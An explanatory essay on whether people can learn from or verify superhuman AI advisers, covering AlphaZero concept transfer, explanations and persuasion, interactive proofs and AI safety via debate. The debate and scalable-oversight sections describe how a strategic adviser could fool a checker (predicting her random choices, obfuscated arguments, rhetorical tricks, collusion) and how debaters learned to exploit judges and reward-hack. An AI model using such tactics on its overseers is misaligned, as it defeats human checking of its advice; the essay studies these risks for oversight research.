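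AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero that were missing from human chess.

They first had to find such ideas inside the program. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. At each step of a continuation, its neural network produces thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a list of weights, v, that distinguishes the continuation AlphaZero chose from one it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal numbers at the same step of the two continuations, the weights must satisfy this condition at every step:

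v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For ideas about what to avoid, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights meet the condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero.

This search also found familiar ideas and quirks that apply to only one position. To select useful concepts, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they could not reconstruct those concepts better from AlphaZero's games than from human games. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

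The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the method doesn't produce a description in words.

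| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved a quarter of the puzzles before studying and almost half afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the protection around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn hasn't moved, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before and two of four afterwards.

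Comprehension requires applying an idea to a new case, so the grandmasters seem to have comprehended part of what AlphaZero had discovered, even though nobody could put it neatly into words. Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions may miss some of the concepts' depth.

The study is small, however, and had no comparison group of players who practised on unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though Schut and colleagues think players of this level do that anyway. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than reported. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the reported standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, was only 0.12. But the grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, which by the usual formula implies a standard error of at least 0.3.

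Schut and colleagues discarded every concept that failed their test of teachability, so even a much larger study of this design could not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn. The 97.6% does not measure how much is unteachable either, since many of those candidates may have been old or useless ideas. The test also used another chess program as the pupil, and a concept that is easy for a program to learn may be hard for a person.

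### Go after AlphaGo

Go players learned from machines without anyone selecting the lessons for them. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and in 2017 developers released other superhuman programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have made. They scored each move by subtracting the difference, in percentage points, from 100. For example, a move that leaves a player with a 52% chance of winning, when KataGo's move would have left 55%, scores 97.

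The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Until 2016, the first move to break with all known sequences was on average 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.1 points worse. Other moves improved by 0.6 points over the same period, so the novel moves improved by 1.1.

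The players had evidently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. To test for memorisation, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where players have no memorised answer to repeat because 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. Professionals also responded better when an opponent made a move that the program would not have made.

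This evidence is observational, and other changes in professional Go around 2016 may have contributed. KataGo is also not a neutral measure of play. If it shares a blind spot with the programs that players studied, it would rate mistakes copied from those programs as improvements. Games against strong opponents would eventually expose a bad enough mistake, but fields without wins and losses lack that check.

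### Designs that physicists could not explain

Judging whether scientists have learned something from a machine requires a test of understanding. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed one in 2005. They say a phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands how gases behave can tell, without calculating the pressure, that a sealed container on a fire may burst.

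Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, apply this criterion to machine discoveries. They argue that even if an oracle correctly predicted the result of every experiment, scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. A program might find the best material ever for storing energy, but chemists would gain no new understanding unless they could use the underlying principle elsewhere without a computer.

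Scientists have sometimes learned a general principle from a computer's result. Researchers simulating ammonia under high pressure expected to find ordinary molecules packed densely, but found alternating layers in which some molecules had lost a hydrogen atom to others. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases, and could then apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running the simulation.

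Mario Krenn, a physicist whose programs design experiments, used de Regt's criterion to build an algorithm called Theseus. It represents an optical experiment as a graph, a network of points and lines, and removes the parts the design doesn't need. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say people can usually understand the result immediately. One Theseus design produced entangled particles and signalled when it had succeeded. The physicists saw which structure made the design work and extended it to more complicated kinds of entanglement.

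They were less successful with detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from violent events such as black hole collisions. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that used about 1.5 million processor-hours to search for new designs. It found 50 that were more sensitive in simulation than Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for each task. The best design for observing exploding stars was on average 1.6 times as sensitive as Voyager, which would multiply the expected number of detections by 3.8.

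The 2023 paper says that the physicists could explain several of these designs. One unusual feature, for example, is that two 36-watt lasers each feed one arm of the detector, whereas Voyager splits the light of one 152-watt laser between both arms. But Krenn and Champion report that half a year of analysis did not reveal the overall idea. The physicists could calculate by hand or with software that the designs worked, but they could not see why. The two accounts are compatible if the physicists understood some of the parts but not how they work together. The detectors had passed a test of sensitivity but, unlike the chess concepts, no test of whether they could be taught to people.

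Krenn and Champion think such cases will become more common, and they propose building a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries in words and pictures, answer questions, and set exercises to check whether its students understood. This is close to Carter's translation layer, but it usefully adds a test. They doubt that people could learn as much by looking inside the machine, since people don't study each other's neurons to learn physics. They have not yet seen a practical effort to build such a teacher.

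It is uncertain how far these findings extend to much stronger advisers. Chess is a favourable case. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it was trained without human games. The grandmasters were therefore adding to ideas they already shared with AlphaZero. They were also among the best players in the world, with decades of practice. Nobody has comparable experience of redesigning a society's institutions, and a new idea about how to do so might depend on many others that people also lack.

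### Following advice too much or too little

People who have no time to learn must decide whether to accept the machine's answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the system, but to do worse than the system alone when the system was better.

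The systems in those experiments are now old, so the averages don't show how well people work with today's. But the pattern is what we would expect if people cannot tell which of a system's answers are wrong. If they could tell, they would accept the right answers, replace some of the wrong ones, and do better than the system alone. Without that ability, a person will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, like the doctor who overrode a more accurate diagnostic system in a random half of their disagreements. As systems improve, people will have fewer errors to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

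Experts can rely too little on a system even when they have just seen how good it is. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles and then chose another. The paper suggests that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. If so, a person can learn an idea well enough to think of it and still trust her habits more.

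Less experienced people tend to make the opposite mistake and trust the advice too much. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper, summarises experiments in which Xu and colleagues gave lay people and primary care physicians AI advice about skin conditions, with different kinds of explanation. The explanations made the lay people more likely to follow the system uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its mistakes. If an AI adviser were better than every human, even experienced physicians could become as likely as lay people to follow its mistakes.

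Relying on a system can also distort people's judgement of their own accuracy. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cheatle and Banks, which found that people who handed over part of a diagnostic task had poorly calibrated confidence. Some were confident but inaccurate, and others were accurate but not confident. Both errors matter because people use their confidence to judge when to overrule the adviser or ask for another opinion.

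### Whether explanations help

A good explanation should help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Lack and colleagues report that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to a system's advice, but do not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. They also cite evidence that specific explanations make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In a study of chatbot answers, even random citations seem to have increased trust.

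Getting people to follow more advice can improve their decisions even if they get no better at judging it, as long as the adviser is good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right, and a user follows 80% of both the right and the wrong ones. If explanations raise this to 90%, she follows 95 more right recommendations and only 5 more wrong ones. But if the system is right only half the time on an unfamiliar kind of question, the same explanations lead her to follow 50 more of each per 1,000 recommendations. She trusts the system more but is no better at telling when it is right, and she is worse off unless her own judgement on those questions is no better than chance.

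An explanation can fail even when it contains evidence of a mistake. In an experiment that Lack and colleagues describe, clinicians saw explanations that gave importance to opposite features of a case, and many did not notice the conflict. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said "the model must know something I don't". That would often be reasonable with a superhuman system, but it would also excuse every error the system made. The clinicians would not be able to tell by rereading the explanation whether the system had information they lacked or was wrong.

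Before they answer, many current AI systems generate intermediate text that looks like reasoning, known as a chain of thought, which improves the accuracy of the answer. Users may see this text, a summary written by a smaller model, or only labels such as "reflecting" and "evaluating". Studies have found that a chain of thought does not always represent how the model reached its answer. A user who finds it sensible may therefore be approving an argument that played little part in the answer.

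Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning encourages deference in two stages. First, the text resembles human thought, so people see the system as the kind of thing that could judge a question for them. Second, if they also believe that it is more intelligent or better informed than they are, they let it do so. The first stage does not lead to the second on its own. People know that their neighbours can think, but would not ask most of them to calculate a dose of medicine. Lack and colleagues therefore say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference, and their paper contains no experiment testing whether it does.

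They also warn against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. A system that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans may be poor at finding rarer diseases, whereas a doctor who is good at the first would probably have some skill at the second. Human abilities tend to occur together in ways that a machine's may not. Someone could make this mistake by trusting an AI system's advice about how to elect a parliament because it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

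They recommend that AI literacy training caution people against asking models for reasons. This goes further than the evidence supports. A reason may contain something a person can check, such as a quotation, a calculation or the location of a shadow on a scan. Someone who checks it no longer depends on whether the explanation describes the machine's inner workings. But people rarely check. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Google's AI-written summaries, in which users clicked a source link less than 1% of the time.

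Making explanations more faithful would not solve this problem. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer accurately describes a bad process, but the reader must still recognize that the process is bad. A chess grandmaster can often do this by playing out the suggested line. A legislator who reads a faithful account of why a machine recommends a reform may have no similar way to test it.

### When the adviser is persuasive

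An adviser can also give reasons that convince people without informing them. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results show that existing systems can change people's minds and behaviour more effectively than experts in persuasion can. They don't show that the systems mislead people, though a system can win an argument or raise money without being right.

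The more likely an adviser is to convince a person of a claim if it is false, the less she learns from feeling convinced. She should treat that feeling as she would a second expert's agreement, multiplying her odds that the claim is true by the probability of being convinced if it is true, divided by the probability of being convinced if it is false.

Suppose a mediocre speaker convinces a listener of 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, her feeling convinced raises its probability to 80%. A much better speaker might convince her of 98% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The same feeling then raises the probability only to 52%. She might feel just as convinced by the better speaker, or even more so.

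The more persuasive adviser may still deserve more trust. If it has been right 99% of the time on similar questions and is not strategic, a listener should believe it, and she will usually be right. But her evidence is its track record, and her feeling of conviction adds almost nothing. People who confuse the two will put too much trust in a persuasive adviser that has no record, or has one only in another field. As advisers become more persuasive, the probability of being convinced could approach 1 for both true and false claims, and feeling convinced would stop being evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts doesn't show how close today's systems are to that point, because it doesn't measure how much better they are at arguing for true claims than for false ones.

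A better test of whether people have understood an adviser is whether they can solve new problems without its help. The grandmasters took such a test, and Krenn and Champion want their teaching system to set one. A student who only feels that she has understood will usually fail it. However, the test is no more reliable than its answer key. In the chess study, AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the correct answers, which was reasonable because its moves are known to win games. If a strategic adviser supplied both, a student could get full marks for believing whatever served the adviser's goals. The answers would then have to come from someone else or from real outcomes, such as wins and losses in chess.

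## Checking a stronger reasoner by questioning it

A checker can sometimes ask a machine questions whose answers she already knows, even on a subject where the machine knows far more than she does. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a machine with a camera tells her that one is red and the other green. She shows it the balls, one in each hand. Then she puts her hands behind her back, secretly tosses a coin, and swaps the balls if it lands heads. She shows them again and asks the machine whether she swapped them. She can check its answer because she knows what she did.

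If the balls differ in colour, the machine can be right every time. If it can't tell them apart, it has to guess, and its probability of answering correctly in all 20 rounds is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. Someone who at first gave the claim only one chance in a thousand should think it about 99.9% likely after 20 right answers. The woman is then justified in believing that the difference exists, although she can't see it and still has no idea what it looks like.

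She has verified that the machine can tell the balls apart. It might be using a small scratch, and no number of rounds would show her that the balls differ in colour. Her evidence is also hard to pass on. A friend who watches a video of the test can't rule out that she and the machine agreed on the swaps beforehand, whereas anyone can rerun a proof in Lean. A minister would therefore have to question the machine herself or trust the person who did.

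### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the general theory of such tests in 1985. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited power but that she has no reason to trust. The procedure must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, a prover that follows the rules can convince the checker.
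- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince her, whatever it does, except with a small probability.

Soundness covers every possible prover, so the checker, like someone who runs a proof through Lean, doesn't need to know what the prover wants.

A checker works in polynomial time if the number of steps she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game like Go with a limit on the number of moves. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, which Adi Shamir used to prove that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

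### The sum-check protocol

A prover claims to know the total of the polynomial g(x, y) = x²y + x + 2y over all inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values (0, 2, 1 and 4) are easy to add, and their total is 7, but the checker can also confirm this without adding them.

She first asks the prover to add up g over y only, which leaves a polynomial in x. An honest prover sends g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x² + 2x + 2. She checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total. Then she replaces x with a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 10. The prover must now send g(10, y), and she checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to the previous polynomial's value at x = 10. Finally, she picks a random y, say 3, and works out g(10, 3) for herself.

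| | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 7 | 8 |
| Polynomial in x | x² + 2x + 2 | x² + 3x + 2 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Its value at x = 10 | 122 | 132 |
| Polynomial in y | 102y + 10 | 112y + 10 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 112 = 122 | 10 + 122 = 132 |
| Its value at y = 3 | 316 | 346 |
| The checker's own g(10, 3) | 316 | 316 |

The lying prover passes every check except the last. To defend a total of 8, it has to send a false polynomial in x, and two different polynomials of degree 2 have the same value at no more than two points. Unless the checker picks one of those points, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round. It must then send a false straight line, which meets the true one at no more than one point. The probability that the lie goes undetected is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101, or about 3%. If the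 checker picked her numbers from a range of a billion, it would be at most about three in a billion.

This saves a lot of work when there are many variables. With 40 variables, the total has more than a trillion terms. A machine that adds a billion terms a second would need about 18 minutes, and a person could never do it. The checker needs only 40 rounds of short sums and one value of the polynomial at the end.

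Many questions that don't look like sums can be written as sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y), and adding up its values counts the cases in which the statement is true. Shamir extended the method to claims such as "White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move…". PSPACE includes games because claims about who can win them take this form. A checker using the method could become nearly certain that White can force a win without itself learning anything about how to play.

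### What the theorem requires

The claim has to be precise enough to turn into a polynomial. Nobody knows how to do that for the claim that a reform will make a society better off.

The prover must also be unable to predict the checker's random choices. If it knew that she would replace x with 10, it could claim a total of 26 and send x² + x + 12. This polynomial equals 12 at 0 and 14 at 1, which add up to 26, and it equals 122 at 10, just as the true polynomial does. The prover could answer honestly from then on, and she would accept a total almost four times too high.

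Finally, the checker must not make mistakes. Random slips are mostly a nuisance, because they make her reject true claims and she can repeat the test. Predictable mistakes are much worse. If she always gets 54 when she multiplies 7 by 8, a prover with this information may be able to steer the calculation towards that multiplication.

The theorem also assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power, which lets it convince the checker of any true statement in PSPACE. A real machine has limited computing power, so it might reach a correct conclusion and still be unable to carry out its side of the proof.

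### Debate before a human judge

Most advice comes in ordinary language, and people can't draw a random point from an argument about interest rates. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting a second AI system choose what to question. Two systems each give an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

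Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. Its opponent asks for separate counts of the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number. The judge has to check some addition and then test whether that number is prime by dividing it by the 168 primes below 1,000. She can then tell who was lying without counting the primes herself.

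In theory, debate can settle as much as interactive proofs can. A polynomial-time judge who watches two systems play perfectly can decide any problem in PSPACE, as long as the number of turns can grow with the length of the question. She doesn't need random numbers, because the opponent does the searching. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places she has to read in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a few more.

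The prime-counting method also works for a simulation in which each step follows exactly from the last, but not when chance plays a part. For example, a system might forecast that a reform will go well for 30 years in a row, although each year has only an even chance of going well. Its opponent can challenge any single year, but the judge will find that year's result plausible, even though the whole forecast has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. An opponent can sometimes expose such a forecast by finding a measure on which chance outcomes don't average out as they should, but Irving and colleagues doubt that this is always possible and left the problem open.

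They also intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Developers would reward a system for winning, and if honesty is the best way to win, the system should learn to be honest. People could then ask it questions without holding debates, but they would be relying on its training, since nobody would have checked the particular answer they received.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A real opponent may know that a false argument has a flaw but be unable to locate it, as a perfect opponent always would. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses large numbers to explain it.

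Suppose a system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a quick test, based on Gary Miller's, which shows that the number has factors but not what they are. The liar divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Finding it would mean finding a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that quickly. If the opponent picks a range at random, the liar divides it into ten again. After six rounds, there is about one chance in a million that the opponent's chosen range contains the factor.

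In this case the opponent could ask the judge to run the quick test herself. An argument about a drug or a reform will rarely allow such a test, and a judge who sees the opponent fail to find a fault will tend to side with the liar.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol in which a prover still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give probabilities. In the example, the estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and also that one of the ranges certainly contains one. The prover then chooses a range and says whether 90% is too high or too low. It earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error, but only if it gets the direction right. Most likely it picks a range that contains no factor, where the estimate is off by just 10 percentage points. If it divides that range into ten and hides the flaw again,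 the next estimates will be off by about one point. The prover also earns a reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's opinion of the main claim. A prover that can't find large errors to exploit therefore does best by telling the truth.

At the end of each debate, a person judges one small claim directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every subquestion it breaks the problem into and its argument is stable. They also prove that, whether or not the argument is stable, an estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can keep that prover's average reward low. Three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by redefining stability.

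An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't change its conclusion much. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong for the majority to be lost. If each part of an argument has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Here ρ is 4, because 100 is a quarter of the 400 favourable studies.

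A proof with a thousand steps is far less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 1,000. The case for a reform would also be fragile if it depended on fifty predictions all coming true. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical steps and keeping their protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

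The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor that is 64 when the prover breaks each claim into two parts and about a billion when it breaks each into ten, so the prover would have to use only a few parts per claim. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it gives reason to expect good behaviour from a trained system but does not certify any one answer. Like the theorem about interactive proofs, it assumes the judge's own decisions are right.

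### How well people judge debates

In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier, not a human. Irving and colleagues gave two programs a picture of a handwritten digit and let each reveal three pixels to the classifier, which couldn't see the rest. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with the six that the programs chose. When the program arguing for the wrong digit didn't have to name it in advance, accuracy fell to 74.4%.

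In later experiments with language, between 2022 and 2024, debate tended to help when the debaters had read a text hidden from the judge, and much less when everyone had the same information. A hidden text lets the honest side win by quoting the right passage. But a stronger reasoner's advantage is often that it can do more with facts the judge already has, which seriously limits debate as a check on superhuman advice.

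In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), and hid no text from them. Roughly half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Some participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half of the cases and the false one in the rest.

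| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, groups deciding by vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain for individual judges is smaller than it looks. They started below 50%, so guessing at random after reading the debate would still have improved their accuracy by about nine points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when these judges are combined with those who later discussed the debate with others. Before any discussion, about 61% of the combined group were right. The discussions did not improve accuracy, and the voting results come from regrouping the same people's answers.

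A judge who is right 61% of the time shouldn't overrule an adviser that is right 95% of the time, just as the doctor shouldn't overrule the more accurate diagnostic system. The judge's confidence is somewhat useful, since judges who rated it at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident.

Weak verdicts can still be useful in large numbers. If 101 judges were each right 61% of the time and made independent errors, their majority verdict would be right about 99% of the time. Similarly, a developer who trained a system on thousands of debates could average out random errors. But people's errors aren't independent when they share a misconception or respond to the same tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved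 the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Training on such verdicts would reward a system for learning these devices.

Evidence from debate training is mixed so far and comes from studies with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that systems trained through debate were less prone to reward hacking (getting high marks without doing the task properly) than systems trained on ordinary feedback from an AI model. Carro and colleagues also mention work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

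### When the gap in ability grows

A lone adviser becomes harder to judge as it gets stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which AI advisers argued for an assigned answer, which was false half the time. Judges agreed with the stronger advisers more often, and so they were less accurate. This means that people get worse at noticing false advice as the adviser gets stronger, not that they do worse with better advice.

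Debate may avoid this effect, since the liar's opponent gets stronger too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities debate questions from several datasets and judge the debates. On a dataset about common misconceptions, stronger debaters were no better at fooling a given judge, but stronger judges were harder to fool. On another, neither the debaters' nor the judge's ability made much difference.

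Engels and colleagues then estimated what would happen if people used a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, used that one to check the next, and so on. They measured gaps in ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. For debate, they estimated that a chain of checks across a gap of 400 points in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time, and less often for stronger systems. Long chains are risky because every check has to work, and three checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The estimate is rough because it is based on older models, whose ratings come from a website where users vote for the answers they prefer.

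A judge can also benefit from a helper who is more capable than she is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve programming problems and logic puzzles, another criticise the solution, and a weaker one judge it. Their scoring gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections without testing them. Because they tested only five combinations, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

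A superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge. But the judge would have to check its objections, which gets harder as they become more sophisticated. An objection to a program may include an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can test. Almost all of the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's opening statement, so one good objection of this kind may help the judge more than a long exchange.

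Very weak judges may do better if the two systems work through their disagreement together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. The format suits judges who are bewildered by arguments between experts. But it removes the conflict that is supposed to expose lies, and two strategic advisers could agree on whatever conclusion suited them both. They might also collude in a debate, but there each can gain a reward by exposing the other.

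These results come from AI judges, whose abilities are easy to vary. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the human judges all read debates by the same model, so it can't show whether people would judge debates between much stronger models better or worse.

### Claims in concepts the judge lacks

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages. The two sides agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. One side then denies that there is only one free functor. A reader who doesn't know any of these terms can still see that this side is wrong, and she doesn't need to remember the rest of the proof. In theory, debate is just as powerful when the judge can follow only a few statements at a time, provided that each is of reasonable length.

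People can judge some claims without understanding the concepts involved, but only if those concepts are used according to rules that people know. The reader can't tell whether the three statements that both sides accept are true, and if the systems share a mistaken assumption, neither will challenge it. Irving and colleagues add that people use many of their own concepts in ways nobody has managed to formalise. For example, an economist who calls a country's institutions fragile is not applying a rule that a stranger could check. A superhuman adviser might have thousands of concepts like this, and its opponent would have to explain an error in one of them to a judge who has none of them.

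An adviser may also need a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't know. It would first have to convince her that the method is sound, which Irving and colleagues think could be impossible. They suggest that judges reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and can defend that admission against its opponent. This would protect people from some false answers but leave the question open.

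The two-ball test doesn't require the checker to understand the difference she is testing for, so it may work in some cases where debate fails, but only if she can control that difference herself. Consider a machine that is supposed to detect pain in fish. A biologist could take two injured fish, toss a coin to decide which one gets a painkiller, and have the machine identify the treated fish. If it were right 20 times in a row with different fish, she could be confident that it detects something the drug changes. But that might be a muscle reflex rather than a feeling, and more rounds wouldn't help her decide, because she controls which fish gets the drug but not which fish feels pain.

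## Deciding by track record, trial and limited loss

A farmer who can't judge a machine's reasons for recommending a new seed can sow one field with it and compare the harvest with those of her other fields. If the seed fails, she loses only that field's harvest. Judging advice by its results, as she does, requires neither comprehension nor a proof. How far this can replace comprehension depends on how much harm a mistake does and how soon people notice it.

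### How sure a person has to be

Suppose that following some advice brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, compared with ignoring it. If p is the probability that it is right, following it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when:

p > L/(G + L)

If the gain from following right advice equals the loss from following wrong advice, a person should follow any advice that is more likely to be right than wrong. If the loss is 99 times the gain, she should follow it only if she is more than 99% sure it is right. She can apply this rule without knowing the adviser's reasons, as long as she has some other way to estimate the gain, the loss and the probability that the advice is right.

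Doctors can use this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, attribute it to Pauker and Kassirer and write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is equivalent to the earlier formula. In the earlier example, where a doctor has to be 92% sure before she gives a dangerous treatment, the harm is 11.5 times the benefit.

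The threshold also depends on how the patient weighs the possible harms. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80% of dangerous clots but makes 2% of patients bleed seriously. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if her risk of a clot is above 2.5%, which is 2% divided by 80%. If she thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. An adviser that knew her exact risk would still need to know how bad she thinks a bleed is compared with a clot.

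Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice, which can happen when the event a treatment should prevent is also part of the definition of the disease. Someone judging a reform could make a similar mistake. If "right" means that the reform succeeds, G must be the benefit of success, not an average that already allows for failure.

### What a run of successes shows

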